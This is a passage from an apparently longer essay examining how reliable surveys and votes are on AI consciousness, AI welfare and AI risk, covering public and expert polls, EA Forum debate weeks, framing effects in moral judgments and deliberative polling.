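A question can also leave unclear whose welfare is at stake. In the same survey, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers agreed that developers should start implementing safeguards now against potential risks and harms, but the statement didn't specify who might be harmed. The result would be poor evidence of concern for AI systems, especially since 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

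### Estimates by date

Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024, recruiting them through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey respondents. They also emailed researchers from the list of conference and journal authors that AI Impacts had used. Of the 9,407 who received the invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part. The emails mentioned AI but not consciousness.

Respondents estimated when the first AI system with subjective experience would exist, using one of AI Impacts' two formats. Some gave probabilities for fixed years, and others gave years for fixed probabilities.

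| Format | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The two question formats give fairly similar forecasts for the next few years but very different ones for the end of the century. When people were asked for a probability, the public's median chance that AI systems will have subjective experience by 2100 was 60%. When they were asked for a year, the chance had already reached 90% by 2075. Part of the reason is that people who had to name a year couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, half the public gave at least a 25% chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. Their chance can't rise above 75%, so any year they named for 90%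 overstated their confidence. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in the year when the chance reaches 50%, so that date is safer to quote than the 90% date.

Respondents also disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. Researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI already had subjective experience was 1%, but their mean estimate was 12.5%. Since the lower half of the answers lay between 0% and 1%, the upper half must have averaged about 24%.

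Even specialists can misquote these figures. The researchers' median probability for AI consciousness was 25% within ten years and 70% by 2100, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports these numbers as the percentages of researchers who expected it by those dates. A median of 25% means that half of the researchers gave a probability of 25% or more. The share who thought AI consciousness by 2034 was more likely than not could be anything up to half.

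### Specialists and philosophers

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that one will exist at 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

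The 50% date is again 2050, as it was for AI researchers and the public. These are not three independent confirmations, because Caviola and Saad defined the event differently. Their definition was stricter, because of the welfare threshold, but also broader, because it included simulations of human brains. It would be a coincidence if both events really had a 50% chance of happening by the same year. Perhaps people choose 2050 because it is a round number and comfortably distant, much as they choose 5% when they want to say that a risk is small.

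Other forecasts in the survey depend on an assumption that is easy to leave out when quoting them. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent thought digital minds could have the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. The same group's median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would be created by 2040 was 40%.

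Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that they probably overrepresented people who find the idea plausible or important. The 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers suggests how much this could matter. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked which kinds of things have some conscious members. About 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards including current AI systems. For future AI systems the figure was 39%, with 27% against and most of the others neutral. A single conscious AI system in the distant future would be enough to justify a yes. Even so, most philosophers did not lean towards yes, while at least half of Caviola and Saad's respondents were 90% sure or more that digital minds are possible.

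Recent surveys include few neuroscientists and philosophers who specialise in consciousness, though their opinions would be the most useful. Caviola and Saad's survey included 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Dreksler and colleagues say future surveys should cover consciousness experts, among others.

A larger sample of specialists would still give ambiguous answers if each person supplied only one number. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) quotes a review by a large team of scientists and philosophers, who concluded that conscious AI could realistically be built in the near term "if computational functionalism is true". This is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. So a forecast of conscious AI has two parts:

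chance by a given date = chance that computers can be conscious × chance that someone builds a conscious one by then, if they can

One researcher might be 90% sure that computers can be conscious and think that, if they can, there is a 28% chance that someone will build a conscious one by 2034. Another might think there is only a 25% chance that computers can be conscious, but be certain that, if they can, a conscious one will exist by 2034. Asked how likely it is that a conscious computer will exist by 2034, both would answer about 25%. Rapid progress in AI should raise the first researcher's estimate but not the second's, while a good argument against functionalism would lower both. Asking for the two parts separately would show whether a group disagrees about philosophy or engineering.

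### What the public believes about today's systems

The longest series of polls on the subject is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run since 2021. AIMS draws a new sample each time, so it is a repeated cross-section rather than a panel, although the institute calls it longitudinal.

When the Sentience Institute first ran its survey in 2021, about 18% of Americans thought that sentient robots or AIs already existed. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. In late 2024, 17% said yes. The share saying yes barely changed between the first two polls, even though ChatGPT was released in that time and millions of people began talking to fluent chatbots. Many of those who said yes may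 not have been judging particular systems, and would have said much the same about whatever AI existed. That seems more likely than equal numbers of people changing their minds in each direction.

The number of people who appear undecided depends on whether a survey lets them say so. In 2021, 35% of respondents thought that AI sentience was possible, 24% thought it wasn't, and 42% were uncertain. But when the Sentience Institute asked for the chance that AI would be sentient within 100 years, the average answer was 60%. If everyone who thought it impossible answered 0% and everyone who thought it possible answered 100%, the uncertain group must have averaged 61%. So either some people gave a substantial chance to something they had called impossible, or people who didn't know whether AI could ever be sentient thought that it probably would be.

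Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 people about ChatGPT, and 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*. The university of one of the two researchers announced the result under the headline *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes*. That headline overstates the finding, because the 67% counts anyone who attributed even slight experience to ChatGPT, and such a person might well answer "no" or "not sure" if asked simply whether it is conscious.

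| Question about existing AI | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | US public, late 2024 | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| The same question | US public on Prolific, late 2024 | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |
| How likely is it that AI has subjective experience? | US public on Prolific, May 2024 | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Does ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness? | 300 Americans, published 2024 | 67% at least some |
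| Are some current AI systems conscious? | Philosophers, 2020 | 3% accept or lean towards |

Estimates of how many people think AI consciousness is possible in principle also vary. Lucius Caviola, interviewed for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, put the figure at about 23% of ordinary people, compared with 35% in the 2024 AIMS survey.

Some of the variation in the table comes from who answered. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the AIMS questions from 1,099 Americans on commercial panels and 1,510 on Prolific, surveyed in the same two months. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and in most cases differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap. The researchers treat the commercial sample as the better guide to US opinion because it matched the census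 more closely.

The commercial sample's higher scores on moral concern for AI may also reflect acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which varies between survey platforms. That sample scored higher on every index that Pauketat and colleagues compared, including perceived threat and caution about sentient AI, and acquiescence would produce this pattern. Testing reversed versions of the AIMS statements would show how much of the gap it explains.

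Wording matters at least as much as the choice of platform. In the late 2024 AIMS survey, 57% of Prolific respondents who expressed an opinion supported a ban on developing sentient AI. A few months earlier, also on Prolific, Dreksler and colleagues found that 31% supported a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience and 41% opposed one, which is 43% support among those who took a side. "Sentient AI" may bring film robots to mind more readily than "subjective experience" does, though neither team tested that explanation.

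*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reviews experiments on the features of a chatbot's text that make people think it is conscious. Emotional language, stories about itself and phrases such as "I might be wrong" all strengthen this impression on average. But *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a study which found that the same feature can raise one respondent's estimate and lower another's. Poll results could therefore shift if chatbots began to talk differently, even if nothing else about them changed.

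### Does expertise steady moral judgment?

Philosophers' answers might be less sensitive than the public's, since philosophers spend their careers examining such judgments for consistency. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

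Each person read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one story, someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it only by killing a person directly, for example by pushing him into its path. Respondents rated how morally good or bad each act was. Of all respondents, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when the sidetrack story came first, and 45% did when it came second. Philosophers showed about the same shift as everyone else. Among the 99 specialists in ethics who gave usable answers, the share rose from 26% to 56%. This was a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

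They also tested whether wording changed people's choices. In one scenario, an unusual disease will kill 800 people, and officials must choose between a safe programme, which saves 200 for certain, and a risky one, which has a one in four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the risky programme when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described by how many would die. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

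Half the respondents had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They spent nearly twice as long on the questions, but the effects were no smaller. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue.

David Mandel has argued that choices like these can be rational if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same words should then have had the same effect when the story came second, but answers were closer to an even split when it did. The evidence that order affects views on general principles is weaker. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) describes an earlier experiment in which the order of the stories also changed which principles philosophers endorsed. In the later experiment, order made no real difference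 to whether philosophers endorsed the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, with 59% endorsing it when the sidetrack story came first and 62% when it came second. Philosophers may have firmer views on principles than on cases.

Experiments that compare two groups also can't show how many individuals would contradict themselves. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same people different versions of moral questions, and their results strengthened the case that framing makes such judgments unreliable. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes more cautiously that the experimental evidence is real but not strong, because many studies have methodological problems.

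None of these experiments was about AI, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that the philosophy of mind still needs testing. But philosophers of mind, like moral philosophers, rarely find out that they were wrong, so it would be surprising if their judgments about machine consciousness were immune to the same effects. Dreksler and colleagues sensibly randomised the order of the main blocks of their survey.

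### The same dilemma a week later

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked them again six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. People changed their rating 49% of the time, though often by only about a point. In 14% of cases they switched between "should" and "should not", moving 3.6 points on average.

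Few of the changes seem to have come from further thought. Of the 241 people who returned for a third round, 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and those people made only about a sixth of the changes. People who had changed a rating once were also more likely to change it again, though a considered change of mind should last.

Helzer and colleagues had earlier reported the same correlation, 0.66, in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), and took it as a sign of consistency. But they correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of single dilemmas. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a five-answer average with a reliability of 0.66 implies a reliability of only about 0.28 for each answer. An average of five ratings as reliable as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's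 would reach about 0.91. Seven-point ratings carry more information than yes-or-no answers, which may explain much of the difference.

In further studies, Helzer's team had people make 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect the answers. The contexts shifted everyone's answers, but people who were more willing to sacrifice one life for many in one context tended to be more willing in the rest, and the combined scores were almost perfectly consistent. This is good evidence of a lasting difference between people, but not that a person's answer to any one question will last. Most polls on AI consciousness rely on single questions.

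### Invented answers or honest uncertainty

Converse would have suspected that the people who reversed themselves had no opinion. We can test this roughly using the six dilemmas. If all the reversals had come from people who answered every dilemma by tossing a coin, those people would have made up about 27% of the sample, and about 73% of the sample would have had no reversals. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 41% would have had none. The actual figure was 46%, so the instability was spread widely, with most people unsure about one or two dilemmas and fairly settled on the rest. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account of mixed considerations much better than the idea that some people have opinions and others don't.

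Opinions on AI consciousness may be less settled, because most people have practised moral judgment all their lives but have hardly thought about machine experience. Dreksler and colleagues mention limited prior reflection as a reason to doubt that their respondents' answers are stable. The steady AIMS totals and the 90% dates that many respondents can't have believed also suggest that these opinions are unsettled. Most people probably work out a year or a percentage only when a researcher asks for one.

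The uncertainty behind the number is still real. When AIMS included a "not sure" option, 38% of the commercial sample chose it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, both groups rated their confidence in their own forecasts at about 52% on average. Specialists who have thought about the subject for years also disagree, so being undecided is a reasonable response to the evidence. A yes-or-no question would turn this doubt into answers that look random, and a researcher might then mistake someone who is undecided after careful thought for someone who had never considered the matter.

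Researchers could distinguish people with a settled doubt from people making up an answer by surveying them twice and asking for a probability as well as a yes or no. Someone with a settled doubt might say "yes" in March and "no" in June but would put the chance of AI consciousness near 40% both times, whatever question came before, while someone making up an answer might say 10% in March and 60% in June. None of the AI surveys above reports such a comparison, so we can't tell from their totals how many respondents belong to each group.

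The general direction of opinion is safer to quote than any exact figure. Across wordings and samples, few people say outright that today's systems are conscious, and many more think later ones could be. Most exceptions come from questions where even the slightest degree of experience counts as a yes.

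## What do votes in online communities show?

Most people who answer polls on AI consciousness have hardly thought about the subject, but users of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum had been debating digital minds for years by July 2024. The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the first week of that month, the Forum asked its users to vote on the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority".

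Toby Tremlett, who runs the Forum's events, put the statement on a front-page banner with a slider from disagreement to agreement. Users placed an icon that identified them anywhere on the slider and could move it as often as they liked during the week. More than 558 people voted.

### Five percent of what?

A footnote defined "priority" as 5% of the movement's unrestricted talent and 5% of its unrestricted funding, meaning people and money that could go to any cause. Someone who thinks the right figure is 3% supports the cause by any ordinary standard, because 3% would be a big increase for a field that received very little. But they disagree with the statement under this definition. The user who raised this example during the week thought such a person should vote "strongly disagree", which would put their icon next to those of people who would give the field nothing.

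Tremlett replied that he would treat "half agree" as some percentage under 5%. The user still preferred to disagree strongly, because others might read half agreement as support for 2.5%, or for 5% with reservations. Two people who both favour 3% could therefore choose positions far apart on the slider. Tremlett left the banner unchanged because so many people had already voted.

Users also disagreed about how many people and how much money 5% represented. To estimate 5% of the movement's talent, one user took 5% of the 8,983 lifetime members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, and got 449 people. Another counted only people who worked at EA organisations and got about 67. Estimates for 5% of the money ranged from $10 million by the end of 2025 to $50 million a year.

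Many voters may have ignored the footnote. The user who arrived at 449 complained that they felt like the only person all week who had paid attention to the definition. Another user then admitted to considering whether AI welfare deserved more effort in general, not whether it deserved 5%. The general claim is much easier to accept, and the agree-disagree format already encourages people to agree.

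### Fifty-three people who moved

In *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, Tremlett reports that 53 people changed their minds by a quarter of the slider at least once, more than the 25 he had hoped for. Unlike the members of a panel, voters didn't have to answer again, so a person who voted on Monday and never came back counts as someone who didn't move. The other 90% of voters therefore may not have had stable opinions. The share of people who moved after reconsidering is 9.5% if all 558 voters reconsidered, and 30% if only 177 did.

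The threshold also excludes smaller changes. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas, many of the changed ratings moved by only about a sixth of the scale, which would be too little to count as a change of mind in Tremlett's figures.

A move also doesn't show that the vote was unreliable. The week was meant to change minds, and someone who moves after reading a good argument has really changed their opinion. The Forum asked people who moved to name the posts that had influenced them, but only 30 did. By this measure, the second most influential post was Tremlett's announcement of the event. Perhaps some users found the 5% definition there and corrected a vote based on a misreading. The software may also explain the ranking, because it automatically credited a post whenever someone changed their vote on a slider inside it.

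### Who voted, and what they could see

Pollsters who start with a list of people to contact can calculate how many refused, but a forum vote has no such list and counts only those who choose to take part. To vote, people had to visit the Forum that week, notice the banner and care enough to use it. Those who found AI welfare fascinating or absurd were probably more likely to vote than those who thought it mildly worthwhile. This self-selection could increase the share of votes at both ends of the slider without changing the average.

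The Forum's next debate week, in October 2024, allows a limited check on whether people who care enough to comment vote differently from other voters. That week, 564 people voted on whether an extra $100 million would be better spent on animal welfare than on global health. On a scale from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), the average was 0.70. The 146 voters who also left a comment averaged 0.72, which means the other 418 averaged just under 0.70. The comparison doesn't show how users who didn't vote would have answered.

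An average of 0.70 could come from 70% of voters fully agreeing and 30% fully disagreeing, or from everybody agreeing mildly, so we also can't assume that 70% agreed.

Voters could also influence each other. The Forum hid the results until a user clicked to see them, so that people could vote without knowing what others thought, but anyone could look before voting. The icons showed who each voter was, so a user who looked could see how a respected researcher or a possible employer had voted, as well as how most people had.

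Votes came in throughout the week, but more came near the start, and first votes far outnumbered changes. The final result therefore includes many opinions that people formed before most of the discussion had taken place. The arguments they did read were also not a random selection, since six of the seven highest-scoring posts came from authors Tremlett had approached. He probably got better posts that way, but different authors would have raised different considerations.

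After the week ended, an organisation asked Tremlett for the votes to help with its fundraising, and he supplied a tidier copy of the public data. That may be a better use of the votes than estimating what the community thinks, because a named vote is fairly good evidence about the person who cast it, even if the voters as a group don't represent anyone else.

### A prompt for discussion

Tremlett concluded that his next statement should be either unambiguous and empirical, or clear and about values. The October statement came closer, since it named a sum of money and an alternative use for it. *All Forum events I've been involved in retrospective* compares the first three debate weeks:

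| Statement, in brief | Date | Votes | Comments on the week's posts | Share of time spent on the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare should be a priority | July 2024 | 559 | 221 | 5% |
| An extra $100 million does more good in animal welfare than in global health | October 2024 | 564 | 814 | 18% |
| Reducing the chance of extinction beats improving futures in which we survive | March 2025 | 370 | 457 | 4% |

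The clearer statement received almost four times as many comments as the one on AI welfare, with about the same number of voters. But Tremlett also chose a less niche subject, so the wording may not be the reason for the increase. Users still complain about how he words the statements, and he expects they always will.

Tremlett judges the debate weeks mainly by the discussion they cause, especially long exchanges in which people change their minds. By that standard they have done well. But a statement that is good for discussion can make the vote a poor measure of opinion. In *Propose a debate topic* (2026), Tremlett advises choosing a subject on which the average reader has no "knee-jerk opinion". Converse would expect answers to be least stable on those subjects. Tremlett also recommends statements that will split the community, and thinks the October statement nearly produced too much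 agreement. If an organiser chooses statements because they are likely to divide people, an even split may only reflect that choice.

The same conflict arose in March 2026, when Tremlett asked users to help him word a statement that a world where AI goes well for humans would, by default, "also go well for other sentient beings". He explains in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (2026) that AI going well for humans might mean that humans stay in control or only that they survive, and that "sentient beings" might mean animals, digital minds or both. One user asked whether "by default" meant a chance above 50% or above 99.9%.

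Tremlett suggested three narrower versions. The first was about where people should direct their efforts, the second was about whether animals would fare badly without extra work on their behalf, and the third was a forecast of what an advanced AI would value. Because these were different kinds of claim, a user could consistently agree with one and reject another. One reader worried that nearly everyone would reject the first because it set such a high bar, and that people would easily agree with the second. titotal objected to "aligned superintelligence" because it assumed a view of AI progress that many people don't share.

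The user who asked about "by default" still liked statements with some room for interpretation, because people can then discuss whichever version matters most to them. This user recognised that such statements also make the votes harder to interpret. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if the aim is to hear new arguments, which this user valued more than measuring the community's opinion.

In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva liked several past debate weeks but thought that spending one publicly trading extinction off against other risks and benefits could be counterproductive. In jackva's view, the debate might alienate people outside the movement, and settling the question would change little because few projects differ predictably in which of these they serve.

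### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Surveys that members of a community send directly to their colleagues avoid some of these problems. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Of these, 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been

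- because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety
- because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted

The medians were 20% and 30%. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They also cover more than extinction. In later comments, Bensinger said he would count the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value as drastic, while other readers assumed that most of it had to be lost. One respondent found the word "drastically" so unclear that they tried to give an answer between two readings of it.

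Bensinger added a note to the first question, asking people to compare our future with one in which ten thousand top researchers had worked on AI safety for the equivalent of 200 years. In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, he invited Forum users to guess the results before he released them. One user, who was not a respondent, wrote that reading the note had changed his own answer from 2.5% to 4%. Some respondents reported larger differences between readings of the second question. One answered 56% but would have said 38% on a literal reading. Another answered 50% but thought the most plausible narrow reading deserved about 15%.

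Even specialists had trouble settling on numbers. One refused to give single figures and answered 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second. Another, who had answered 68% and 63%, warned that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily change the answers by tens of percentage points. A third, however, had thought about such questions for years and found that the answers, 10% and 30%, had barely changed in the past two years.

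*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes a similar survey from August 2020, to which 75 of 135 researchers responded. Their median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. The figure from Bensinger's second question was higher, at 30%, even though that question largely left out catastrophes from war and deliberate misuse, which the 2020 question included.

Differences in who answered may explain part of the gap between the two surveys, but MIRI's staff account for little of it. Of the people who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Those five gave a mean answer of 80% on his second question, but respondents who named a different employer still had a median of 26%.

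The answer options may explain more of the difference between the medians. Bensinger let people write any number, while the earlier survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Slovic and Monahan's clinicians gave much lower estimates when their scale had more room for small probabilities, and the earlier survey's list could have had the same effect. The two surveys also went to different sets of organisations, and Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so their effects can't be separated. The medians differed by a factor of three even though the response rates, 38% and 56%, were far above AI Impacts' 15%.

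The earlier survey included a simple protection against non-attitudes, or opinions made up on the spot. It asked how likely each kind of AI catastrophe would be, assuming one occurred, and told respondents to skip any kind they had thought about for less than an hour. Even so, their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

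Even flawed surveys like these can correct people's guesses about what their colleagues think. Five of the six Forum users who published guesses at the median answer to Bensinger's first question guessed too low. Bensinger, however, had guessed too high. He had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations to put a similar risk above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in roughly that group did.

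### Would people say the same in private?

People may also know what they think and say something else. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. If a vocal minority shames supporters of a reform, many of them may claim to oppose it, and the reform can look unpopular even though most people privately want it. Kuran distinguishes this from self-censorship, or keeping quiet. On a public slider, a nervous user could falsify their preference by placing their icon at a position they don't hold, or self-censor by not voting.

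There is no direct evidence that this happened in the AI Welfare Debate Week, because the Forum held no secret ballot to compare with the public one. The user who favoured a strong "disagree" over a half "agree" did consider how others would read the icon, but to avoid being misunderstood rather than to hide an opinion.

There is slightly more evidence of pressure on estimates of AI risk. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one person recalled giving lower probabilities of transformative AI than usual when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. The same person had worried that answering a 2020 survey honestly would make the community look weird, but did so anyway.

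If many people lower their estimates in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones. Bensinger's medians were higher than most published estimates, but another user pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than his. Bensinger's survey was also not fully anonymous, because he had respondents' names and removed them before publishing the data. He acknowledged that people who knew he thought the risk was high might have felt pressure to agree.

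*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* points to a different gap, between machine-learning researchers' calm public discussion of advanced AI and surveys in which half of them give at least a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Preference falsification would explain that gap, but a simpler explanation is that researchers who write 10% mean "unlikely but possible" and are not hiding any alarm.

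Expressive responding is a different kind of insincerity, in which people exaggerate or contradict their real belief because the answer is satisfying to give. In 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's. About 15% of Trump's voters said his crowd had more people in it, although it was visibly smaller. They could see the answer, so many of them were probably showing support for Trump.

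A Forum user might likewise drag an icon to the far end of the slider to show support for AI welfare or to mock it, and a worried researcher might write 95% to express alarm, though nobody has shown that either happened. Schaffner and Luks could detect insincere answers because the photographs showed which answer was right. There is no similar check for answers about AI welfare or the chance of catastrophe.

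Giving votes consequences would discourage empty gestures. The Forum does this once a year in its donation election. In 2024, 485 users ranked charities to decide which would get about $15,000. Much of that was other people's money, however, so voters could still make a gesture without giving up much themselves. It would be easier to test for social pressure with a split-ballot experiment, in which the Forum would show the names of a random half of voters and hide those of the rest.

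## Do opinions settle when people are informed and discuss?

Voters in the EA Forum's debate weeks chose to take part, and many voted before most of the discussion had happened. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to avoid both problems. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. Fishkin wants the poll to show what people would think if they knew more and had thought harder.

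### A weekend in Manchester

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, describe these steps:

1. Interviewers put questions about crime policy to a random sample of British voters. They got answers from 869 people, a response rate of 74%.
2. They invited everyone to a weekend in Manchester a few weeks later, with expenses and £50, and 301 people came.
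3. Participants received a booklet setting out the main proposals, with arguments for and against each.
4. Participants spent five and a half hours in small groups, which the organisers had formed at random. Trained moderators made sure that competing arguments came up.
5. They spent another five hours putting questions to experts and to politicians from the three main parties.
6. At the end, they filled in the same questionnaire as before.

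The complete design also has a control group, whose members answer both surveys but get no briefing and join no discussions. The Manchester poll had no control group.

The average answer changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions, when chance alone would produce two or three such changes. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, and support for a suspect's right to silence rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Support for the death penalty did not change. Luskin and colleagues describe participants as still favoring harsh punishment afterwards, but somewhat less harsh than before.

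### How much change would happen anyway?

Many people can change their answers while the average barely moves. On whether to end the presumption of innocence, the average hardly changed, but 55% of participants gave a different answer the second time. Luskin and colleagues count such changes as a success for the method because they suggest that information and thought affect individuals.

But unreliable answers change too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people changed 49% of their ratings of moral dilemmas after a week in which nobody tried to inform or persuade them. In an experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30% of people changed their answer on a seven-point scale when an AI system helped them reflect, compared with 17% of the control group. The AI system's help therefore accounts for at most 13 of the 30 percentage points.

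The share of people who change their position after a discussion is hard to interpret without a control group. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that in a discussion on vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, 53% of participants changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30% changed theirs on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market. The paper interprets the lower figure as a sign of more entrenched views. That may be right, but roughly 30% might have changed their answers even without the discussion.

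Changes in the average opinion are better evidence because random errors mostly cancel out, but news could still shift everyone's opinions at once. Luskin and colleagues saw nothing in the media that would explain the Manchester results. When they compared participants in a 1996 American deliberative poll with two control groups, most of the changes in opinion remained.

There is less evidence on whether each person's answers became more consistent with one another. Participants left Manchester more protective of suspects' rights on six questions, yet more likely to agree that court rules should favour the accused less. But when Luskin and colleagues averaged each person's answers to fifteen questions on punishment, the standard deviation of those averages rose from 0.157 to 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who answer haphazardly have averages near the middle, so the wider spread may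 mean that fewer people were answering haphazardly. It could also mean that people with coherent views had moved further apart.

### America in One Room

A larger experiment did include a control group. In September 2019, 526 registered American voters met in Dallas for a long weekend, while 844 others answered the same questions at home. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) focus on 26 proposals that deeply divided Republicans and Democrats.

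Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%, as Democrats worried about the cost. The control group's answers hardly changed. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and on 20 they converged significantly compared with the control group. Each party's supporters also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a feeling thermometer.

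People who had started at 0 or 10 on the eleven-point scale became more moderate on every proposal. On all 26, the gap between the two extremes shrank significantly more among participants than in the control group. The comparison is needed because someone at the end of a scale can move only inwards, so random error makes extreme answers look more moderate the second time in both groups.

A narrower gap between parties doesn't show whose opinions changed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should also ask whether deliberation moves everyone's opinions in parallel or changes who agrees with whom. Random noise in people's answers also changes who appears to agree with whom, so that question needs a control group just as much.

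### Ten months later

The new opinions mostly did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020. Participants' policy views had moved considerably back towards where they began, and the remaining change was no longer clearly different from change in the control group.

Voting was different, with Joe Biden leading Donald Trump in October 2020 by 28 points among participants and 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more politically engaged, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. They found no sign that the gap came from differences in who dropped out of the surveys. Still, a lead that large a year after one event is surprising, and people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may differ from the control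 group in ways a questionnaire misses.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that the poll still serves its purpose even though the changes in participants' policy views did not last. It produces a recommendation from people who have just weighed the arguments, and the researchers expect memories to fade as participants return to their usual friends and news. This is a reasonable defence of deliberative polls as advice to governments, but it also means that a deliberative poll does not uncover a lasting attitude that ordinary polls had missed. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the weekend gives people new considerations, but the old ones shape their answers again once they are home.

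The results of deliberation do seem repeatable with a fresh sample. Luskin and colleagues report that eight deliberative polls on energy for American electric utilities produced broadly the same results with different participants and partly different experts. An individual's considered opinion may fade within a year even though a new sample would reach much the same one.

### Do groups push people to extremes?

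The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to make groups more extreme in whatever direction they already lean, because people mostly hear arguments for the majority's view and also adjust their own views to fit in. If he is right about deliberative polls, changes in opinion could reflect who was in each group rather than what people learned.

Luskin and colleagues looked for this in Manchester, across 100 combinations of twenty small groups and five broad topics. In 51 of them, the group moved further in the direction in which it already differed from the whole sample; chance alone would produce 50. Opinions within the group became more alike in 53. The researchers also estimated that being in the group that started out most favourable to a policy, instead of the least favourable, would have left a person only about 4% of the scale higher on average.

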